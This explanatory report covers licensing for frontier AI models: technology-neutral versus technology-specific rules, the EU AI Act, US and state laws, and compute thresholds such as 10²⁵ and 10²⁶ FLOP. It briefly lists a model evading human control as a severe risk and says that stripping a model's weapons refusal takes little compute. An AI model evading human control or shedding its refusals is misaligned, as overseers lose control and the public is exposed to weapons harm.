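# Technology-neutral and technology-specific licensing rules for frontier AI models and compute

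## What a licence is, and what makes a rule technology-neutral

Under a licensing system for frontier AI, a company would need a government's permission to train or release one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments already license banks, power stations and medicines in this way. Whoever drafts such a rule for AI must decide who needs permission, what an applicant must show, who judges the evidence and how the rule changes as the technology does. Each of these parts is technology-specific if it refers to a particular method, design or measurement, such as a type of chip or a number of arithmetic operations, and technology-neutral if it instead names a result, such as a low enough risk of mass casualties. The term in US nuclear law for neutral rules is "technology-inclusive".

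### Permission before the act

A licence is a permission that a person must hold before an activity is lawful. The authority that grants it can attach conditions and can take it away. The word comes from the Latin for "it is allowed". Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, gives a short history of licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The 1217 revision of Magna Carta required a licence for transfers of crown land, and in 1552 Parliament began to license alehouses to control the "abuses and disorders" in them. Opening an alehouse without a licence was illegal, and licence holders took on duties about what happened inside.

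Other regulatory tools resemble a licence. Under a plain registration duty, a company tells the government what it is doing and carries on without waiting for an answer. A disclosure duty also specifies what the company must report. US securities law, for example, requires companies to report specific financial information every quarter and every year. Under liability rules, a company needs nobody's consent beforehand, but courts can make it pay after someone has suffered harm. Under a ban, a company cannot get consent at all.

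Ordinary enforcement, in which a supervisory authority fines companies that break binding rules, comes closer to licensing. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) explain the difference in *Frontier AI Regulation*: a licence lets the authority stop an activity before it starts, whereas a fine comes after a breach. Real programmes can mix these approaches. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, and also subjects them to security assessments and inspections, so its registration works much like a licence.

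*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) treats advance obligations that can end in outright prohibition as exceptional, and gives nuclear technology and human cloning as examples. Anderljung and colleagues describe permission requirements as common in high-risk industries, and list air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because most of the permissions on that list are for selling a product or running a service. Permission to *develop* something is rarer, as Anderljung and colleagues concede, though experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before anyone may test them. A licence can apply either to an activity, such as one training run, or to the company that carries it out.

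### The four parts of a licensing rule

The coverage test determines which models, companies, uses or chips fall under the rule. The safety standard sets what a covered party must achieve or show. Checking means deciding whether an applicant has met the standard, and it includes choosing who decides. Revision is the procedure for changing any of these later.

The parliament of a hypothetical country wants to license large AI models. For each part of the licensing rules, it is considering a technology-specific wording and a technology-neutral one.

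| Part | Technology-specific wording | Technology-neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | Any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations | Any model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon |
| Safety standard | The developer keeps the model on chips with a named encryption feature | The yearly chance that criminals steal the model is below one in a thousand |
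| Checking | Inspectors run a named set of test questions and apply a pass mark | Inspectors weigh any evidence that qualified outside reviewers find convincing |
| Revision | The operation count doubles every two years | Every two years the authority asks whether the law still reaches the dangerous models, and may change any measure |

The parliament can choose from both columns. For example, it could use the operation count for coverage, because developers can work that out in advance, and put the count on the fixed timetable. It could then state the safety standard as a chance of theft and let inspectors weigh any evidence. Two parts of the resulting rule would be technology-specific and two would be technology-neutral, so neither label would fit the whole rule. Keeping the parts separate also lets the parliament replace an outdated number in the coverage test without reopening the safety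 standard.

### One fire door, four kinds of rule

Lawyers and engineers also classify rules by how they direct behaviour, separately from whether they mention a technology. The following example, about a fire door, uses invented figures.

A prescriptive rule for a fire door lists the measures to take, such as using solid timber 44 millimetres thick, steel hinges and a self-closing arm. A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the builder, so a door of any material is acceptable if it holds back fire for thirty minutes in a test furnace. A management-based rule requires the owner to write and follow a plan for working out how fire could spread through the building, choosing suitable doors, inspecting them, keeping records and correcting faults. Under a risk-informed rule, the requirements depend on estimates of how likely and how severe a fire would be, so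 a hospital ward beside a kitchen might need a two-hour door while a passage between two tiled washrooms might need none.

Actual fire regulation has moved along this range. Spinardi, in *Fire Safety Regulation*, describes performance-based design replacing or supplementing the older prescriptive requirements.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules, which the paper calls "technology-based", apply when the company acts, performance-based rules apply to its output, and management-based rules apply to its planning. The paper's main example of a management-based rule is food safety. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every step, pick the points where they can control each one, set a limit for each point, monitor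 it, and record what they did when a reading exceeded the limit. The plants choose the limits themselves and do not need the department to approve the plan, although inspectors can later find it inadequate. A management-based rule can therefore exist without a licence.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude that this approach can work well where companies differ greatly and the regulator has trouble measuring the output. Frontier AI seems to fit at least the second condition. Nobody can stage the catastrophe that an AI safety standard is supposed to prevent, whereas a laboratory can test a fire door in half an hour by burning it. The drawback is that it's unclear what counts as good management, and a plan that looks thorough on paper may not control much.

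In a later presentation, Cary Coglianese places liability in the same scheme. A prescriptive or performance-based rule addresses one contributor to the harm, in this example the door. A general duty backed by liability addresses the whole problem and mandates only the end, which is to keep the occupants safe from fire.

A rule can be risk-informed without being performance-based. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traditionally asked what can go wrong at a reactor and what the consequences would be. According to NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, it now also asks how likely the failure is and what performance is needed. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) treats these additions as separate. Asking about likelihood makes an assessment risk-informed rather than deterministic, while a rule is performance-based rather than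 prescriptive if the regulator fixes the outcome instead of the method. For example, a building code is both prescriptive and risk-informed if its drafters estimate how often fires break out in hospitals and in offices, and how many people each fire would kill, and on that basis require thicker timber in hospitals.

"Performance-based" and "technology-neutral" mean different things, though people often confuse them. "A timber door must resist fire for thirty minutes" is performance-based because it sets a result, but it applies to only one material and leaves steel doors without a rule. "Keep every door on an escape route shut at night" prescribes an action instead of a result, yet it is technology-neutral because it mentions no technical design.

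### Training compute, foundation models and frontier models

Developers train a large AI model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares measuring compute to counting how often the beads of an abacus move. A common legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which a machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to reach.

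*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that legislators like compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can verify it. But compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many different tasks. The language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. "Frontier model" has a looser meaning. Sexton uses it for the most advanced models at a given time, of which he counted seven in May 2026. Anderljung and colleagues use it for highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities posing severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They chose "could" because many of the duties they propose begin before anyone knows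 what the model can do. They exclude narrow systems, such as software that searches for toxic molecules, because they think more targeted rules suit those better.

In plain usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and statutes usually define this by an amount of training compute. If the category is based on how a model ranks against others, last year's dangerous model drops out as soon as better ones appear, whereas a definition based on danger would keep it in.

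President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both technology-neutral and technology-specific criteria for a reporting duty. Its broad definition covered models that performed highly at tasks posing a serious risk to security, but it also required tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Until the Department of Commerce could write its own technical conditions and keep them up to date, a temporary definition used a compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ operations for general-purpose models.

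### How licensing entered AI policy

The proposal reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham points out that nobody can build a nuclear reactor without a licence from a commission, and Altman agrees that AI tools should need a licence too. When Senator John Kennedy asked for concrete reforms, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", tests for dangerous abilities that a model would have to pass before deployment, and independent audits.

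Altman was less settled on which models a licence should cover than on the safety standard and the form of checking. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be an amount of compute, which would have to move up or down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to apply but in his view more accurate, and suggested the ability to help create novel biological agents as one. The choice between a technology-specific test (compute) and a technology-neutral one (capabilities) was therefore there from the start, and Altman left it to Congress.

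The other witnesses favoured different approaches. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a process like medicine approval, in which developers would present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions). Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and argued for rules on particular uses of AI, but when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a scheme broad enough to cover a tool with so many uses. Altman answered that he had in mind later systems on the way to artificial general intelligence, not the models of 2023.

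Objections came within a day. ITIF's *Sudden Push to Require Licenses for Advanced AI Sparks Major Debate* (2023) reported warnings about innovation and small companies, and quoted ITIF's own vice president, Daniel Castro, who doubted that one regulator could understand industries as different as healthcare and transport. Support also continued. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told the Senate that a licensing regime was needed. It also lists a framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which would have made licences depend on largely management-based conditions, namely programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting.

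*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, was the fullest early treatment of the idea. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed licences, though being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim. The paper based its case for regulation on three difficulties, which make penalties after the event poorly suited to these risks: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release.

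Anderljung and colleagues consider two points at which a government could require a licence. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, developers could release a model widely only if it met safety standards. They doubt that this would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally while still testing them. A development licence could therefore require good security and a risk assessment before a new training run begins. But they present licensing as an option for only the highest-risk activities, and thought it might be excessive for the systems of 2023. They also warn that early rules could entrench bad practices and strengthen incumbents, and they admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute.

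In the places with the best-known frontier laws, the general licence has so far remained a proposal. Sexton reports that in May 2026 the European Union, California and New York regulated the development of frontier models, but the US federal government did not. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and, for models with "systemic risk", cybersecurity measures and reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect whistleblowers and require incident reports and published risk assessments. None of the duties he describes requires a developer to get official consent before training. His memo does not cover other countries or anything enacted after May, so it does not rule out a permit requirement elsewhere by December 2026. Bills in Congress would go further than current US law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license private bodies to assess the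 largest developers. Anderljung and colleagues set a condition for requiring permission in advance, which is that models be dangerous enough to justify it. Such models seem less remote than they did in 2023, since Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already restricting their latest models to selected organisations because of their capabilities in cyberattack and defence.

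## The case for and against technology-neutral law

The preference for technology-neutral wording is older than AI policy and comes largely from European telecommunications law. Until 2002, the EU had separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks, although these networks were starting to carry the same services. In that year's Framework Directive, EU lawmakers told regulators to apply one economic test to all of them: define the market, determine whether a company dominates it, and if so choose a remedy. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, call this approach revolutionary for its time.

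In 2009 the EU extended the principle to spectrum licences, which permit a company to use a band of radio frequencies. In the 1990s European authorities had imposed a single standard, GSM, on mobile operators. After 2009 a company with an old GSM licence could in theory run a 4G network on the same frequencies, but it still had to ask the regulator, which checked whether the change would disrupt competition. Neutrality loosened the terms of the licence, but companies still needed one.

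### What the principle can mean

In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) observed that advocates of technology neutrality used the term in several different senses. At least three of these senses matter for AI.

Technology neutrality can mean treating rival technologies equally. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) interpret the EU telecoms definition mainly as barring regulators from imposing a particular type of technology, because the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. They add that judging whether a policy is neutral requires an economic analysis of its effects.

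"Technology-neutral" can also mean regulating effects instead of means. A regulator might cap the radio interference a transmitter causes and let the operator choose the transmitter. Maxwell and Bourreau equate this with performance standards, although the two can differ, as with the fire test for timber doors.

The third meaning is drafting laws so that they still apply as technology changes. Lawn (2014), in *Achieving Technological Neutrality in Drafting Legislation*, discusses a modest version of this problem in statutes that use words such as "document", "signature" and "sealed", which seem to imply paper. A drafter who wants the statute to last has to choose words that also cover electronic processes, including ones not yet invented.

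A rule can apply to every technology in the same terms and still affect them differently. European regulators applied the same economic test to every network after 2002, but the test often led them to make only the owners of copper telephone lines open them to competitors. A spectrum licence that names no technology may also suit one better than the others, because the engineers who divide up the frequencies have some technology in mind when they set the width of each block.

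### Arguments for neutrality

The most common argument for technology-neutral laws is that they last longer. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in "any tangible medium of expression, now known or later developed", which spares Congress from amending it for every new recording device. Maxwell and Bourreau cite the ban on unfair and deceptive practices in the Federal Trade Commission Act. The commission can apply it to a new business model without worrying that it has overstepped its powers.

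Neutral rules also avoid favouring one design. A standard that names a particular technology can quickly go out of date and shut out better alternatives, and it gives large companies a reason to lobby for their own product. The EU's directive on electronic signatures gave special treatment to signatures based on a "qualified certificate" and made with a "secure-signature-creation device". SCL's *How To Make Bad Law* cites it as an example of lawmakers writing detailed technical provisions for the uncertainties of the day instead of specifying the outcome they wanted.

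Technology-specific rules also leave gaps, because a company can escape them by switching to another method that has the same worrying result. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) illustrates this with EU law on genetically modified organisms, and uses the legal scholar Dan Burk's phrase "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the text of a rule while defeating its purpose.

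Maxwell and Bourreau conclude that neutrality matters more when a technology's development is harder to foresee. By that reasoning, frontier AI should be a strong candidate for neutral rules. But they also report that performance standards may be inappropriate where compliance is hard to verify and the risk is high, as with safety at nuclear power plants. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions, so their article can support arguments for or against neutral rules.

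### Arguments against it

Broad wording leaves people unsure what the law requires. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) treats this as a trade-off, because legislation should be both abstract enough to last and concrete enough to give legal certainty. Uncertainty also has an economic cost. Some European telecoms companies complained that they could not plan investment in fibre networks because they did not know whether they would have to share them.

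Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016), goes further and argues that neutrality often defeats itself. His case study is US copyright law, which has had neutral default rules for four decades. Congress has nevertheless revised it countless times, and courts have applied it inconsistently to technologies that do much the same thing. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, summarises the four problems that Greenberg identifies:

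- **Prediction.** Legislators who extend a rule to all future technologies cannot know what this will cost. They are like a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine.
- **Penumbra.** Every law has a fuzzy edge. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which might or might not cover an ambulance. The edge of a neutral law may be especially wide, and because legislators believe it needs no updating, companies may spend years in court over it.
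- **Perspective.** The music-sharing services Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download songs without paying. Courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the services had different designs, so judges brought back the technical distinctions that Congress had left out.
- **Pretence.** Applying old rules to new business models can protect the incumbents for whom Congress wrote the rules.

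Greenberg's alternative is "technological discrimination". Legislators would write rules for categories of known technology, keep the wording neutral within each category, and leave courts and agencies to decide whether a new technology belongs in one. Linford agrees with most of Greenberg's criticism of technology-neutral law but doubts this solution. Using several narrow categories would create more unclear boundaries, and copyright owners might have to wait for an agency to tell them whether they had a right at all. An AI developer with an unusual system would face the same wait under a licensing law that listed types of model.

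Broad wording also moves power away from parliament, because somebody has to decide what the words mean. In a 2010 article on surveillance law, Paul Ohm argued that legislators should often prefer technology-specific laws for this reason. According to *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, a 2025 article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, his point was that specific laws bring the subject back to parliament more regularly. But parliament may not act when the subject comes back. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, finds that forty years of technological change have exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the main US statute on electronic surveillance, and calls for technology-neutral rules.

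Finally, a neutral law can fit badly when a technology brings a new kind of harm. Hildebrandt (2013) and a co-author argue that technology is never neutral in its effects, so neutral law sometimes needs technology-specific law to compensate. The 2025 article applies similar reasoning to AI. A telephone network has a clear purpose, but large AI models can acquire abilities their developers did not plan. Some kinds of model also seem riskier than others, whatever people use them for.

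Koops thinks the right balance between technology-neutral and technology-specific rules depends on the goal of the regulation, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. For frontier AI these criteria conflict, because the technology changes fast but companies planning an expensive training run want to know whether they need permission. Koops suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules, placing them at different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically.

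### The test of the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". The draft definition relied on a list of techniques, and *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) explains that the drafters made the list amendable to keep the definition neutral. The final Act has no such list and covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls this definition future-proof and, "quite surprisingly", technology neutral.

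The duties in the draft EU AI Act depended on what a system was for, and were heaviest for uses in sensitive areas such as education and law enforcement. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) thought it sensible to have different rules for different levels of risk, though they expected some other provisions to be largely ineffective. Rules based on use work for a program that screens job applications, because its developer builds it for that task and can follow the relevant rules. But a large language model has no single intended use, and its developer may not know whether customers will use it to write poems or to mark exams.

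This became a pressing problem after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Negotiators of the AI Act considered separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy objected that two tiers would breach the law's neutrality, insisting that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". DOT Europe, a trade association of internet companies, and other industry groups made a similar complaint.

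The objectors lost in December 2023, when the Parliament and the Council agreed to add rules for general-purpose AI alongside the AI Act's risk classes. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes these rules as a parallel governance track. All providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, summarise the training data and follow EU copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, must also evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act came into force in August 2024.

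The article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation finds that these departures from neutrality significantly improved the Act's durability. The finding rests on a close reading of nine policy documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act, and on an assessment of three features of the Act: how easily its scope can cover new systems, how well it anticipates risks, and how long its supervision is likely to last.

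The general-purpose provisions matter most for scope. The article argues that the Act would have been severely outdated without them, because rules about particular uses do not cover a model that people can use for almost anything. The neutral parts are weaker at anticipating risk. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the details to private standards bodies, many companies assess their own compliance, and the required risk management covers only "reasonably foreseeable" risks. On supervision, the Commission can change the compute threshold and other details without a new law, which the article counts as a strength, though it also raises the concern that this bypasses parliament.

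The argument about scope is convincing, but it does not fully support the finding. The gain came from regulating models as well as uses, which lawmakers could have done in fairly neutral words. The Act defines a general-purpose model mainly by what it can do, which is to perform a wide range of tasks. The compute threshold is the plainly technology-specific part, and the nine documents contain no evidence that it will help the Act last. The article nearly concedes this point when it concludes that what matters is whether neutrality widens or narrows a law's scope.

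Policy documents are also limited evidence of durability. They record what governments, companies and campaigners wanted in the early 2020s, and the article accepts that the Act's resilience is so far only potential. A law with a wide scope can still become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that the Act's provisions for frontier AI refer to "models" rather than "systems", which could become awkward if dangerous abilities came increasingly from the software that connects several models. It credits the updating mechanisms with making the Act more adaptable, but warns that "overspecification can prove a trap".

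Experts also seem unsure about neutrality. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a multi-round survey on European AI policy in which participants rated how much different features help keep EU rules future-proof. The technology-neutral definition and the risk-based approach both averaged 3.61, but ratings of the definition varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.38 against 0.98. The totals imply only 18 respondents, so the survey is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

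### Relying on existing law

Some critics take neutrality much further than France, Germany and Italy did. They argue that if the law should not single out a technology, there should be no AI law at all.

*As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for relying on laws that punish bad outcomes regardless of the means. It points out that killing is already illegal, whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or a machine running AI, and argues that legislators who worry about discrimination should prohibit discrimination itself. The article also doubts that anyone can define AI, and challenges readers to exclude an ordinary light switch from the definition in Colorado's law. The definition in the EU AI Act has similar wording, although the Act's recitals exclude some simpler systems.

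The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts more weight on existing regulators, professional discipline and the common law. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members in a notice that its ordinary rules apply when they use AI, and created no new duties. Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that an AI tool had made up. Cato concedes that old rules can fit new technology badly and obstruct useful products, as the Department of Transportation recognised when it considered amending its rules for driverless vehicles. As a remedy, it suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which an agency suspends some rules for selected companies for a limited time.

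In Europe, *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Turk, 2024), an article in the Wilfried Martens Centre's journal, proposes specific prohibitions that apply regardless of technology, with courts filling in the rest as disputes arise. A ban on predictive policing, for example, would apply whether the police found patterns using AI, Excel or an old officer's experience. Turk prefers Switzerland's plan to adapt its existing laws on matters such as data protection and product liability.

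Turk also appeals to history. England required printers to hold a licence under an act of 1662, and later governments moved from controlling the press to protecting it. He says lawmakers likewise left the internet mostly alone. But his main example, Section 230 of the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, counts against him, because it is a special law written where the general law fitted badly. Congress passed it to shield internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and Turk himself says such rules protected the internet from laws better suited to the printing press.

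Existing law works well for harms that it already covers and that courts can remedy, such as those caused by a biased hiring tool or a fraudulent advertisement. It works less well for the harms that a frontier licence is meant to prevent, because penalties come only afterwards and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the families of thousands of victims. Governments similarly require licences for nuclear reactors, even though killing people with a reactor is already illegal.

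Neutrality between AI and other technologies is also different from neutrality among kinds of AI. A parliament could require a licence for any AI model that poses a high enough risk of mass casualties, however the developer built it. AEI would presumably still object, because it calls the possibility of AI killing people "tiny but grossly hyped" and expects that delaying AI would probably cause more deaths than New York's safety legislation would prevent. It estimates neither number. Much of its disagreement with supporters of licensing is therefore about how likely a catastrophe is, and technology neutrality cannot settle that question.

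## Covering models by the computing power used to train them

Training compute is the most common test for which models a frontier AI law covers, and the most technology-specific. Legislators who use it assume that developers will keep making dangerous models by training them with more compute. Since the first thresholds appeared in 2023, developers have found ways to improve models that add little or nothing to training compute. A compute threshold is therefore easier to defend as a way to choose which models to examine than as a measure of which models are dangerous.

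### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept two ways of estimating training compute. For many large language models, a developer can use the formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from the work that each token causes. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

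Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The figure is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, but well under half of the 10²⁶ that US laws use. Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes both numbers. For closed models such as GPT-4, they must rely on estimates.

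The other method calculates training compute from chip use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP.

Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of training data, so a small model can require more compute than a large one. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² operations to train. Another has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ operations because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

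The formula covers one long run through the training text, but the EU's systemic-risk threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and other work meant to improve the model. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Safety testing does not count, nor do experiments that only informed the researchers. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count either.

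Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For Llama 3.1 the margin makes no difference, because even the low end is 2.7 × 10²⁵. The margin matters for estimates between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, where the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

### Current and former thresholds

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off | Does later fine-tuning count? |
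|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²³, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Another company that modifies the model takes on duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The provider's own fine-tuning counts; the one-third rule applies to other companies |
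| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | No explicit rule |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties for companies above a revenue line | Yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model |
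| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ | Incident reports and published risk assessments, also with a revenue line | Amendments in 2026 brought the text close to California's |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree (2026) | At least 10²⁶ | Risk assessment and reduction, and a system for managing incidents | The decree refers to cumulative training compute |

None of these thresholds triggers a licence.

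The EU's lower threshold stands in for the AI Act's mostly technology-neutral definition of a general-purpose model, which depends on the range of tasks the model can perform. The European Commission decided that listing those tasks was not feasible and that small companies needed a simple test. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that the Commission's consultation draft proposed 10²². The final threshold partly reflects a decision about whom to regulate, because the Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had built purely for research, did not represent the models that the Act should cover.

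The shortcut has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it exceeds the threshold and generates text. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it can do many different things well.

Fine-tuning by other companies is harder to handle. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company modifying Llama 3.1 would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become the provider of a new model, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission justifies a relative test by pointing out that training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. It concedes that few modifications currently reach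 the one-third threshold.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million. It set a separate, fixed threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million.

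Unlike a fixed threshold, a relative one rises as the original models grow. Under the EU rule, a company could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP without becoming its provider, although that is eight times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Both kinds of threshold also miss small but harmful changes, because the size of a modification is a poor guide to its danger. For example, removing a model's trained refusal to help with weapons takes far less compute than teaching it chemistry did.

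### The EU's rebuttable presumption

Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines set out the procedure:

1. Before the main training run, the provider estimates how much compute the model will use in total. Companies have to reserve chips in advance, so they should know this.
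2. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and describe how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring its usage, because later training may take the model over the line.
3. The provider may attach arguments that this model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished.
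4. The Commission decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.
5. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, since making the arguments never suspended them. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

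The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. A provider whose model crosses the threshold risks a fine if it fails to notify the Commission. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

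The procedure puts a technology-specific number inside a more neutral test. In principle, a model's capabilities determine whether it is in the category, and the number determines who has to prove what. A provider cannot take a model out of the category by showing that it has made the model safe. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, and regards a model that needs them as still posing systemic risk.

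A provider can keep its model out of the category by showing that it is well behind the most advanced models. The Commission expects the required level to move as models improve. A model could therefore leave the category without becoming less dangerous, as could happen under any definition based on rank.

### Why legislators chose compute

The main advantage of using compute to decide which models are covered is that the test can be applied before training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a test based on capabilities and risks would be more direct, but points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The argument is particularly strong for a development licence, because before training there is no model to test, but the company has already budgeted for the compute it plans to use. It is weaker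 for a deployment licence, because the authority can then test the finished model.

Compute can also be counted, and Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it correlates with capability. Pistillo, Heim and colleagues add that training needs specialised hardware and costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. A list of dangerous abilities is harder to apply consistently, because two competent testers can disagree about whether a model gives "substantial help" with a weapon. They should get roughly the same answer when they estimate compute by multiplying parameters by training tokens.

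The number of companies affected depends on how expensive frontier training is. Belfield puts the training compute for GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and for GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold increase, and considers another increase of the same size possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power. If training compute kept growing this way, an authority could concentrate on five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, and complying would cost little compared with the run itself.

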